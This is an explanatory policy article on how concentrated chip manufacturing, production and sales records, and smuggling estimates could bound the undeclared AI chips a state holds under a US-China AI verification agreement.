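# How concentrated chip manufacturing limits undeclared AI chips when verification depends on consent

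## What are undeclared chips, and what does an AI agreement need consent for?

An international agreement to limit AI would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation, and each gives the other a list of its data centers and the AI chips inside them. One list has a million chips in forty data centers. Inspectors find every chip in its rack, doing the work its owner reported, but they still don't know whether the country has another data center that it left off the list.

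The chips on the list are declared chips. Undeclared chips are AI chips that a party to the agreement holds but has not reported to the verifier, the body that checks compliance. An accurate list can still leave chips out, so the verifier also wants completeness, meaning that the declaration omits nothing. Both governments in the example have good reason to worry about omissions. A state that keeps to the limit while its rival trains in secret loses ground and gets nothing in return. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, write that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the United States and China can cooperate.

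### Why the agreements count chips

A limit on AI has to apply to something that inspectors can find and count. Baker and colleagues think chips suit this purpose better than other inputs. Electricity has so many other uses that a high reading on a power line might mean a data center or an aluminium smelter. Data and algorithms are hard to find because they take up almost no space, and a trained model fits on a few disks. AI chips are physical objects with a narrower range of uses, and a big training run needs thousands of them, along with the power supply and cooling to run them.

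Their proposal therefore covers only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for multiple months. Chips that one entity controls count together even if they are spread over many sites. Excluding smaller uses spares inspectors from looking into university clusters and gaming computers, but they concede that it also leaves a gap, because a frontier model might be dangerous even when it runs on a modest number of chips.

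Several firms help make an AI chip. Nvidia, the largest designer, does not manufacture its own chips. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, whose fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) print the circuits. For the finest patterns, the fabs use machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of processed silicon. A memory maker such as SK Hynix in South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC or a contractor joins the dies and the memory into one working chip. Server builders mount the chips in machines, often eight to a machine, and the buyer installs those in a data center. Few sites can do the early steps, but a great many can install the finished machines.

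Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China, is about 0.15 H100e. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, even though its larger, faster memory lets it run many models faster.

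We can use the H100e to convert "thousands of chips for multiple months" into an amount of computation. Five thousand H100e running for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at approximately 10^25 operations.

### Looking for what is not on the list

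Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks, each with two parts:

- **1.A** Check that the party really did the training or deployment that it declared.
- **1.B** Check that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. A rule might, for instance, ban certain biological data from training.
- **2.A** Check that nobody is running unreported work on the declared data centers.
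- **2.B** Check that nobody has a hidden cluster of chips, or a large scattered collection of them, that could serve for a violation.

The forty-first data center falls under 2.B, though it need not be a separate building. The paper distinguishes chips hidden in a room of a known data center that inspectors have not entered from a standalone cluster elsewhere. Inspectors with good access have a fair chance of finding the hidden room, but they would first have to know where to go to find the standalone cluster.

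This makes 2.B a different kind of problem from the other three. Suppose that an owner is misusing one in every hundred declared chips. A verifier who picks 300 chips at random from the list, and can tell whether each is being misused, has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is. Now suppose that no declared chip is being misused and the violation is taking place in the undeclared forty-first data center. The verifier can sample only chips on the list, so the chance of catching the violation is zero whether the sample is 300 chips or 30,000.

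Monitoring declared data centers may even make a hidden site more attractive. A state that wants to cheat needs only one way to do it, and it will presumably choose the one where it is least likely to get caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest of the four subgoals. Excellent monitoring of declared data centers is therefore worth little if nobody can check for undeclared ones. They add that a state might also combine several small violations, some on declared chips and some on undeclared ones, that add up to a large one. To guard against this, they suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole.

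A verifier can look for undeclared chips (2.B) in three ways. It can search the territory for hidden sites, hope that someone who knows about one will talk, or work out how many chips the state could have obtained and subtract the ones it has declared.

### Who has to agree to what

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose permission they need. A state can use some alone, some need the suspected state to grant access, and some depend on rules for chip hardware and therefore on the firms that make it. For undeclared chips, it helps to regroup the methods slightly so that suppliers have their own row.

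| Kind of check | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Visits to data centers; cameras, power meters and network sensors on site; interviews with staff | The inspected state |
| Visits to fabs and packaging plants; production and sales records | The supplier firms and their governments |
| Location tracking or activity reports built into the chips | The chip makers, and the states that accept such chips |
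| Satellite images, company accounts, published trade figures, a state's own intelligence work | Nobody |

Declaring how chips were used requires the most from the inspected state. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, this declaration would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which are the most valuable things an AI company has. They want this information to pass through technology that releases a test result and keeps everything else private. Declaring which chips an organization owns, and where they are, reveals much less. A state can also withdraw its consent. A government that has signed an agreement may still turn inspectors away, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation or as a violation in itself. That would give the other side grounds for complaint, but it would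 not tell them how many chips there are.

The checks at the bottom of the table need no permission, but they are limited. Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a meter across, and infrared images can show the heat that a data center gives off. But Wasil and colleagues list ways around each method. A state could put the data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment is expected. They add that energy figures may reveal only large violations. Five thousand H100s in standard servers draw a little over six megawatts at full load, which an ordinary industrial site could plausibly hide. Energy monitoring would also miss chips that are still in their crates, because they draw no power.

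Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowing among the verification methods that need no consent, since an insider can talk to a foreign government without his own government's permission. But they recognize that a determined state could stop its employees from making contact. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but these require the state's consent.

The second row matters most for undeclared chips. Wasil and colleagues place inspections of chip factories with the methods that require the suspected state's approval. That is right for a state that makes its own chips, but most of the chips in this example are made abroad, where inspections would need another state's approval. An Nvidia processor in a Chinese data center started as a wafer in Taiwan, and the records of its manufacture and first sale belong to firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Beijing cannot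 veto what those firms disclose, but somebody else still has to consent, since TSMC guards its production figures and its customers guard their orders.

An importing country also cannot hide legal chip shipments by withholding its customs records, because the exporting country has its own. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for a surge of chip imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities require. They note that a state can defeat this check by making chips at home or using older ones.

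### Denying chips and verifying them

This kind of knowledge is different from the power to cut off supply, although both come from the same few firms. Export controls use that power. A government forbids its own companies, and foreign ones that depend on its technology, to sell certain chips to certain buyers, whether or not the buyers agree. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington can impose such controls without any talks. They were not part of the AI proposal that American officials put to their Chinese counterparts in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

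When the United States refuses to sell chips to China, it learns nothing about what China does with the chips it has, and China learns nothing about American training runs. If both countries agree to hold back, mutual verification requires each to give the other some evidence of its own restraint, which the other cannot produce. Refusing to sell chips can also make verification harder, because a buyer who got chips in breach of another country's export rules has a reason to keep quiet about them that is unrelated to any AI agreement.

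The two governments have started to talk about AI but are not close to such an arrangement. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about its risks and a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither step limits training or provides a way to check a limit, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

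All this supports the objection that leverage over chip supply gives no power to verify an AI agreement. The United States and its partners can use their control over supply to decide how many new chips China can buy, but not to see what is inside a Chinese warehouse. They could threaten to stop sales unless China admits inspectors, and China might sign, but it could withdraw its consent later and would keep every chip it had already received. The threat also weakens as China finds other sources. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under license, "as they try to build out their own chip stack", though he thought China was probably many years behind. On this view, an AI agreement depends on the inspected state's consent whatever happens in Taiwan.

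The reply accepts most of this but relies on information instead of leverage. If nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories, outsiders can estimate how many exist and where the first buyers took them. Suppose production and sales records show that at most 1.1 million H100e can have reached the state with the forty data centers, and the state has declared 1 million. Any forty-first data center then holds at most 100,000 H100e, and the verifier knows this without having found it. The verifier still needs the state's consent to inspections to check what the declared chips are doing, but the limit on hidden chips comes from the production and sales records.

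Under a mutual agreement, each side needs a count of the other's chips. China would have to get its count of American chips from the records of firms in the United States and US-friendly countries, and it may not trust those records.

The reply also depends heavily on how accurate the numbers are. A 5 percent error in the 1.1 million is 55,000 H100e, eleven times the 5,000 in the training run worked out above, so a seemingly precise count could leave room for several serious violations. Smuggling makes this worse because nobody can be sure which country's total should include a smuggled chip, even though the chip is still in the factory's production total. Chips that a state makes in its own fabs never enter the foreign records.

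## How does concentrated manufacturing put a ceiling on undeclared chips?

One to three companies hold nearly all of the world market at each early stage of making an advanced AI chip, from the printing machines to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging.

| What the chip needs | Who supplies it | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML | All |
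| Processor dies from the most advanced fabs | TSMC | About 90 percent |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, among the three |
| Advanced packaging of the type called CoWoS | TSMC | Nearly all |

The 90 percent figure comes from the research group Epoch AI and covers the 3 and 5 nanometer nodes, the manufacturing generations behind today's leading AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no current alternative to TSMC for packaging at comparable scale or yield.

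*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 chip factories, or fabs, that matter for AI chips. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It give a narrower count. They say that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nanometer process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. That count is going out of date, since AMD's MI350 and the seventh generation of Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, already use a 3 nanometer process. Even the wider count is small enough to station a permanent team of inspectors at each site.

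None of this covers chips from older production lines, including the ones China makes for itself.

### Output stops at the scarcest part

A processor without its memory is useless, so the number of finished chips can't exceed what the scarcest input allows. Let D be the number of good dies, M the number of memory stacks and P the number of chips that the packaging lines can join. If each chip takes d dies and m stacks, then

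finished chips ≤ the smallest of D/d, M/m and P.

Nvidia's B200 has two dies and eight memory stacks. Suppose (the figures are invented) that in some period TSMC makes 3 million good B200 dies, the memory makers deliver 8 million stacks, and the packaging lines can handle 1.2 million chips. The dies are enough for 1.5 million chips, but the memory is enough for only 1 million, so at most 1 million B200s can be made in that period, whatever Nvidia or its customers report.

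How useful the limit is depends heavily on which input is scarcest. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12 percent of its advanced dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones. A verifier who knew only TSMC's die output would have to allow for about eight times as many AI chips as those four made, while one who knew the packaging capacity would have to allow for only about a ninth more than they made.

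The tightest limit is estimated from some of the poorest public data. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses trade-press estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. It infers die output from TSMC's revenue, and memory supply from Micron's statements about the market's size in dollars. TSMC and the memory makers know the exact numbers, so a verifier with access to their books would have far more accurate figures.

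With those books, the verifier could also check one supplier against another. Say Nvidia reports 1 million B200s, which use eight memory stacks each, but the memory makers' invoices show 9.6 million stacks shipped for them. The extra 1.6 million stacks are enough for another 200,000 chips, and somebody would have to explain where they went. To hide those chips, a cheat would need to falsify the records for dies, memory and packaging by matching amounts. TSMC keeps two of those three sets of records, which weakens the protection. The independent check comes mostly from the memory makers, which are separate companies in South Korea and the United States.

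Different chips that use the same part also compete for its supply. The H200 and B200 use the same memory, with six stacks in each H200 and eight in each B200. The think tank IFP calculates that, if the supply of this memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. A secret production run would similarly delay another customer's chips, and because chips are so scarce, that customer would probably complain.

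The memory figures contain one real example of a mismatch. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset that compares what chip designers used with what suppliers made, can't assign about 38 percent of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024 to any of the four big designers. That fits with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of American export controls. But the unexplained share also includes designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, partners' inventories, unused capacity and modelling error, and data for a single quarter is noisier than data for a year. Analysts therefore learned from the mismatch where to look, but got the explanation from press reports.

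The rule also has to use cumulative totals because of stockpiles. A state that bought memory in 2024 can put it into chips in 2026, and nothing unusual would appear in the memory makers' 2026 records.

Production delays cause a similar problem even when nobody is hiding anything. TSMC makes the dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or about a third every 16 weeks. An auditor who compares this month's dies with this month's finished chips could therefore find up to a third more computing power in the dies. The gap in the number of dies would be smaller, because part of the growth comes from faster chips, but a careless auditor could still mistake it for theft.

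### From world output to one country's ceiling

All of this gives a limit for the world. To get from there to a single state, the verifier adds up every way chips can enter the state's stock and subtracts every way they can leave it:

undeclared stock = legal imports + diverted imports + domestic production − retirements − declared stock

Diverted imports are chips whose recorded buyer was somebody else. Retirements are chips that have failed, gone to scrap or left the country.

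The verifier will not know these terms exactly. For a ceiling, it takes the highest plausible value for everything that adds chips and the lowest for retirements. The state with forty declared data centers might look like this, in H100e:

| | Best estimate | Value for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 840,000 | 850,000 |
| Diverted imports | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| Domestic production | 110,000 | 130,000 |
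| Retirements | −50,000 | −30,000 |
| Total stock | 1,020,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Declared stock | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| **Undeclared stock** | **20,000** | **100,000** |

Allowing for modest uncertainty in each line has made the estimate of the undeclared stock five times larger. The estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, so nearly all the error in those numbers carries over to it.

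The information for these lines comes from different parties. Legal and diverted imports both appear in the foreign sellers' books, though the diverted ones are under the wrong name. Domestic production appears in the books of the state under suspicion. Retirements depend on the owner's word, so a state that wanted to hide 20,000 chips could report that they had burned out. A cautious verifier would count a chip as retired only after somebody had watched it being destroyed.

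Fast growth makes old records less important. If the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, the last twelve months account for about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, so a missing ledger from 2022 hardly matters. The latest few months are harder to account for, because many of the chips are still between the packaging line and a data center.

### The count from the top down

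Koopmanschap and Barten, who work with the Existential Risk Observatory, subtract the chips they can trace from the world total. They use Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which assigns the leading AI chips sold in recent years to the companies that own them. They report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips have a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to others, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They write that much of the 4.5 million can probably be traced as well, which leaves "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They take that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

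These figures must be in H100e, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, and Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent of the world's computing power. Both match the paper's figures, since a quarter of 20.2 million is about 5 million, and 1.12 million is 5.5 percent of 20.2 million. The number of physical chips in China is much larger. In Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia's models for the Chinese market and Huawei's own chips already total about 1.5 million units by late 2024, equivalent to only about 430,000 H100e.

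This slip doesn't affect the paper's argument, because the paper measures hidden clusters in H100e. It would matter to an inspector who had to count chips, since a million H100e could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) or more than 6 million H20s.

The last step, from 4.5 million to about a million, is a judgement, and the paper does not list the owners expected to be found. Epoch AI's other figures allow a rough check. The 15.7 million seems to be the combined holdings of seven companies. The five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 14.3 million, or 71 percent of the overall total, according to Epoch AI. Its *Methodology* adds about 550,000 for xAI and 852,000 for CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI.

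That leaves 3.36 million H100e outside China to trace. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined, so naming all 15 would account for less than about 850,000. Tesla has disclosed another 120,000, which would leave around 2.4 million untraced. The biggest candidates are what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, projects promoted by governments outside the United States but mostly owned by companies. They brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, so they could plausibly account for much of the 2.4 million. A ceiling "on the order of a million" is reasonable if somebody does that tracing. Until then, the public figures support a ceiling closer to 2 or 3 million.

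The total is also as of the end of 2025, and it leaves out Nvidia's unsold inventory, which was then worth $21 billion, or about 30 percent of a quarter's sales. The 1.12 million for China leaves out smuggled chips, so those would be somewhere in the 3.36 million.

A verifier that knows who owns a chip can ask the owner about it, but may still not know where the chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold just 15 percent of the 20.2 million, though it was looking only for large sites.

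### How large a shortfall would stand out?

Suppose a verifier estimates from production and sales records that a state holds 2 million H100e, and the estimate could be wrong by 20 percent either way. The true stock is then between 1.6 and 2.4 million. If the state declares 1.7 million, the verifier has no grounds to accuse it of hiding chips, because the declaration could be true.

So a state that has 2 million chips can leave out 400,000, and its declaration will still fall inside the range. If the verifier's estimate is too low, the state can leave out more. With a true stock of 2.4 million, it could declare 1.6 million and hide 800,000.

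| Possible error | Range for the stock | Can go missing if the estimate is right | Can go missing if the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.6–2.4 million | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| 5 percent | 1.9–2.1 million | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 percent | 1.98–2.02 million | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.25 percent | 1.995–2.005 million | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If the verifier knows the stock only to within 5 percent, the state can still hide 100,000 H100e, twenty times the 5,000 that the 10^25-operation training run needed. The verifier would have to know the stock to within 0.25 percent to notice 5,000 missing chips.

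The table makes detection look easier than it is because it treats the error as a hard limit, while a real estimate has some chance of being off by more. If 5 percent is one standard error, and the verifier wants to catch 95 percent of cheats while accusing no more than 5 percent of honest states, the hidden stock has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 330,000 H100e.

Outsiders' estimates currently fall around the first two rows. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales runs from 15 percent below its central figure to 17 percent above. For the H20, it runs from 23 percent below to 30 percent above. The interval for CoreWeave is much narrower, from 5 percent below to 2 percent above, because CoreWeave is a listed company that has published its number of chips and its power capacity. Yet even though CoreWeave has no reason to hide anything,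 its chip counts give 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, while its power capacity gives 734,000. The difference of 47,000 H100e would supply more than nine of those training runs.

Some of these errors shrink when a verifier adds up many quarters, because a chip it assigns to the wrong quarter still counts in the total. Other errors, such as a wrong price per chip, don't shrink this way. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from Nvidia's revenue by assuming a price per chip, and if that price is too high, the estimate is too low for every quarter that uses it.

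Revisions to the data show roughly how large the problem is. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that a correction on 15 April removed about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent of the world total, because the model had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" owners. This error was as large as the entire amount that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. The *Changelog* also reports that the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip fell in March from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. A verifier relying on the earlier figure might have accused the United States of hiding 1.1 million chips, about 740,000 H100e, that never existed.

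The Trainium2 figure was corrected because Amazon disclosed its volumes. Company records can remove most of this kind of error, and without them China would find it hard to check the American side of a mutual agreement. Google builds its TPUs mainly for its own data centers, so few customers' purchases could confirm how many it has. Epoch AI's interval for TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, which is wide enough for several hundred thousand H100e to go unnoticed.

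Nuclear inspectors have worked with this problem for decades. They take the plutonium or uranium a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, because the measurements have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. The inspectors have to decide whether the difference is too big for these causes to explain.

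The uncertainty in measuring a plant's plutonium grows with the amount the plant processes. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb. If a plant separates 800 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is about 8 kilograms, or one bomb's worth. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, the same 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth.

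Chip production is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that shipments of TPUs from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to reach 2 million H100e. One supplier therefore shipped as much in three months as the entire stock in the example above. A 5 percent error in counting those shipments would be 100,000 H100e a quarter.

The comparison also shows how to reduce the large errors above, which come from outsiders estimating the number of chips from revenue and prices. Inspectors have to weigh and sample plutonium in solution, but they simply count finished fuel assemblies at a reactor, which have numbers on them. Finished AI chips are also separate objects, and their maker can give each one a serial number. Someone with a list at the end of the packaging line could count new chips with close to zero error. Only the earlier steps are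 like the plutonium solution. Some dies on every wafer are faulty, and a fab that overstated how many it scrapped could keep good ones aside, so the verifier would need to see the scrap.

### Counting chips before looking for data centers

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should focus on tracking chips and treat the search for data centers as a supplement. They give three arguments.

- **Hidden data centers may be too hard to find.** Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, and if that made the run 30 percent more expensive, a government set on cheating would pay. Each site would draw only as much power as 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centers in the world already have more than 10 megawatts.
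- **Chips are what the agreement is about.** A rule that opened every medium-sized data center to inspection would take in classified government networks, and most of the buildings would have no AI chips in them. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80 percent of data center power went to other work. The inspectors would end up looking for chips anyway.
- **The chips come from few places.** Watching fewer than 20 fabs is easier than watching thousands of buildings that could each hold a cluster.

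Their argument about the fabs is strongest for chips that have not been made yet. The plan is to establish where every chip is on a starting date and then track it, with a chain of custody from the fab to the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if every new chip enters monitoring when it is made, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. The verifier can at least use the supply ceiling to decide when to end that search.

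The most detailed plan for doing this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Supply chain records would help locate existing chips, alongside mandatory reporting and intelligence work.

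Article VI of the draft covers production. The notes to it on If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring HBM production and die fabrication first, then following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly, and also tracking key inputs such as EUV machines. The fabs also make phone processors, but an inspector could identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, so the phone business could continue largely undisturbed.

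Under the draft treaty, members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from each other, but not to buy the machines that make them. A fab can keep producing chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful. The drafters worry most about a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry and then leaves. Non-members would get neither chips nor machines, which would give them a reason to join.

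If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be to stop making new AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on this as the worst case, and think it feasible because there are so few plants to shut. The ban would still require inspectors in the fabs to confirm that the lines were making only other kinds of chip. The companies and governments that own the plants would also have to agree to the ban. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze commercial or sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's controls.

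Whichever version governments chose, the exact count would begin when inspectors arrived. If production kept growing at 2.5 times a year, tracked chips would make up 60 percent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84 percent after two. The verifier would have only the rough ceiling for chips sold before the inspectors arrived, until those chips wore out.

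## How many finished chips have left the recorded supply chain?

Diverted imports would be the least certain import figure in a real ceiling for China. Legal imports are much easier to count. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, or about 220,000 H100e, before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A 30 percent error in that figure would move the ceiling by 66,000 H100e, while the same report's range for chips smuggled into China is 1.3 million H100e wide.

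### The first buyer and the present location

A company that ships AI chips can record each chip's serial number, buyer and delivery address. It doesn't know where the chip is a year later unless the owner truthfully reports the location or somebody goes to look.

The chip maker often doesn't deal with the final user. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale leaves a record with a different company, perhaps in a different country, and a verifier has to combine these records to establish a chain of custody. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of IFP says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge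 of export controls, currently has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

The best-documented example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia servers and rented them out. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

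Outsiders still can't tell whether 50,000 chips are in Southeast Asia or in China, even though the import figure is known fairly well and the maker of the chips went to look for them.

Nvidia's sales ledger would also have missed some of Megaspeed's imports. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found large later shipments. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) explains that Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, so Nvidia's ledger would list those chips under the customers' names. When senators asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he gave no number.

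### Estimating the leak from both ends

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips physically smuggled into China by the end of 2025 totaled 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of the AI computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the interval, they would provide more computing power than all the chips China had bought legally or made itself.

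Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips separately at each of these two points.

The estimate of diverted chips starts from twelve alleged cases in indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. One is the US case against Supermicro employees, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers (about 141,000 H100e). The other concerns Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips (about 111,000 H100e).

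Epoch AI discounts these allegations and then scales them up for the cases nobody has caught. It runs thousands of random draws, but a calculation with middle values comes out close to its answer:

1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints, plus the ten small cases, come to about 190,000 H100e.
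2. It takes off about a fifth for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves about 150,000.
3. It assumes that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. Dividing 150,000 by a quarter gives 600,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the third step, estimating the share of diversion that is detected. If only 10 percent is detected, the 150,000 becomes 1.5 million; at 60 percent, it becomes 250,000. Epoch AI gives the top of its range for this share as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note. It bases the middle value partly on its estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also find the earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has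 observed the actual share, so an estimate based on tax evasion is still a guess.

The estimate based on resales does not need a detection rate. Reporters for the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips in China in 2024, and some of them described the size of their orders. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), which gives a range from under 8,000 chips a year to 1.8 million. It then scales the result up, assuming that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The simulation draws from the whole of both ranges and gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the whole period, with a 90 percent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

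The two medians are close, which offers some reassurance, but the evidence behind them overlaps. Some cases inform both estimates, and a server that a reporter saw for sale in China may be one of those in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion estimate. This raises the median, because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and it also narrows the interval. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, which seems doubtful because both rely on what journalists and prosecutors managed to find.

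### Why the known cases are not a minimum

Feldgoise tells Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI is more careful and says the true total could be higher or lower than its sum of nearly 300,000 H100e. Some smuggling surely goes unnoticed, but courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. If Nvidia is right that it has now found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips, the sum drops from 282,000 to about 171,000.

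It could also rise quickly. Grunewald cites a report by *The Information* that one network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined, although some of them may be Megaspeed's.

Epoch AI still thinks it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That claim is slightly stronger than its own interval supports, because the interval implies about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

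### Three figures that are not three estimates

People who cite a number for chip smuggling often leave out the unit and the period. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gave the first widely used estimate: a median of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together.

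| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 |
| Cited by Tavenner | 2024–25 | over 450,000 | not given |

(The H100e figure for CNAS is Epoch AI's conversion. Medians for single years don't add up exactly to the median for both.)

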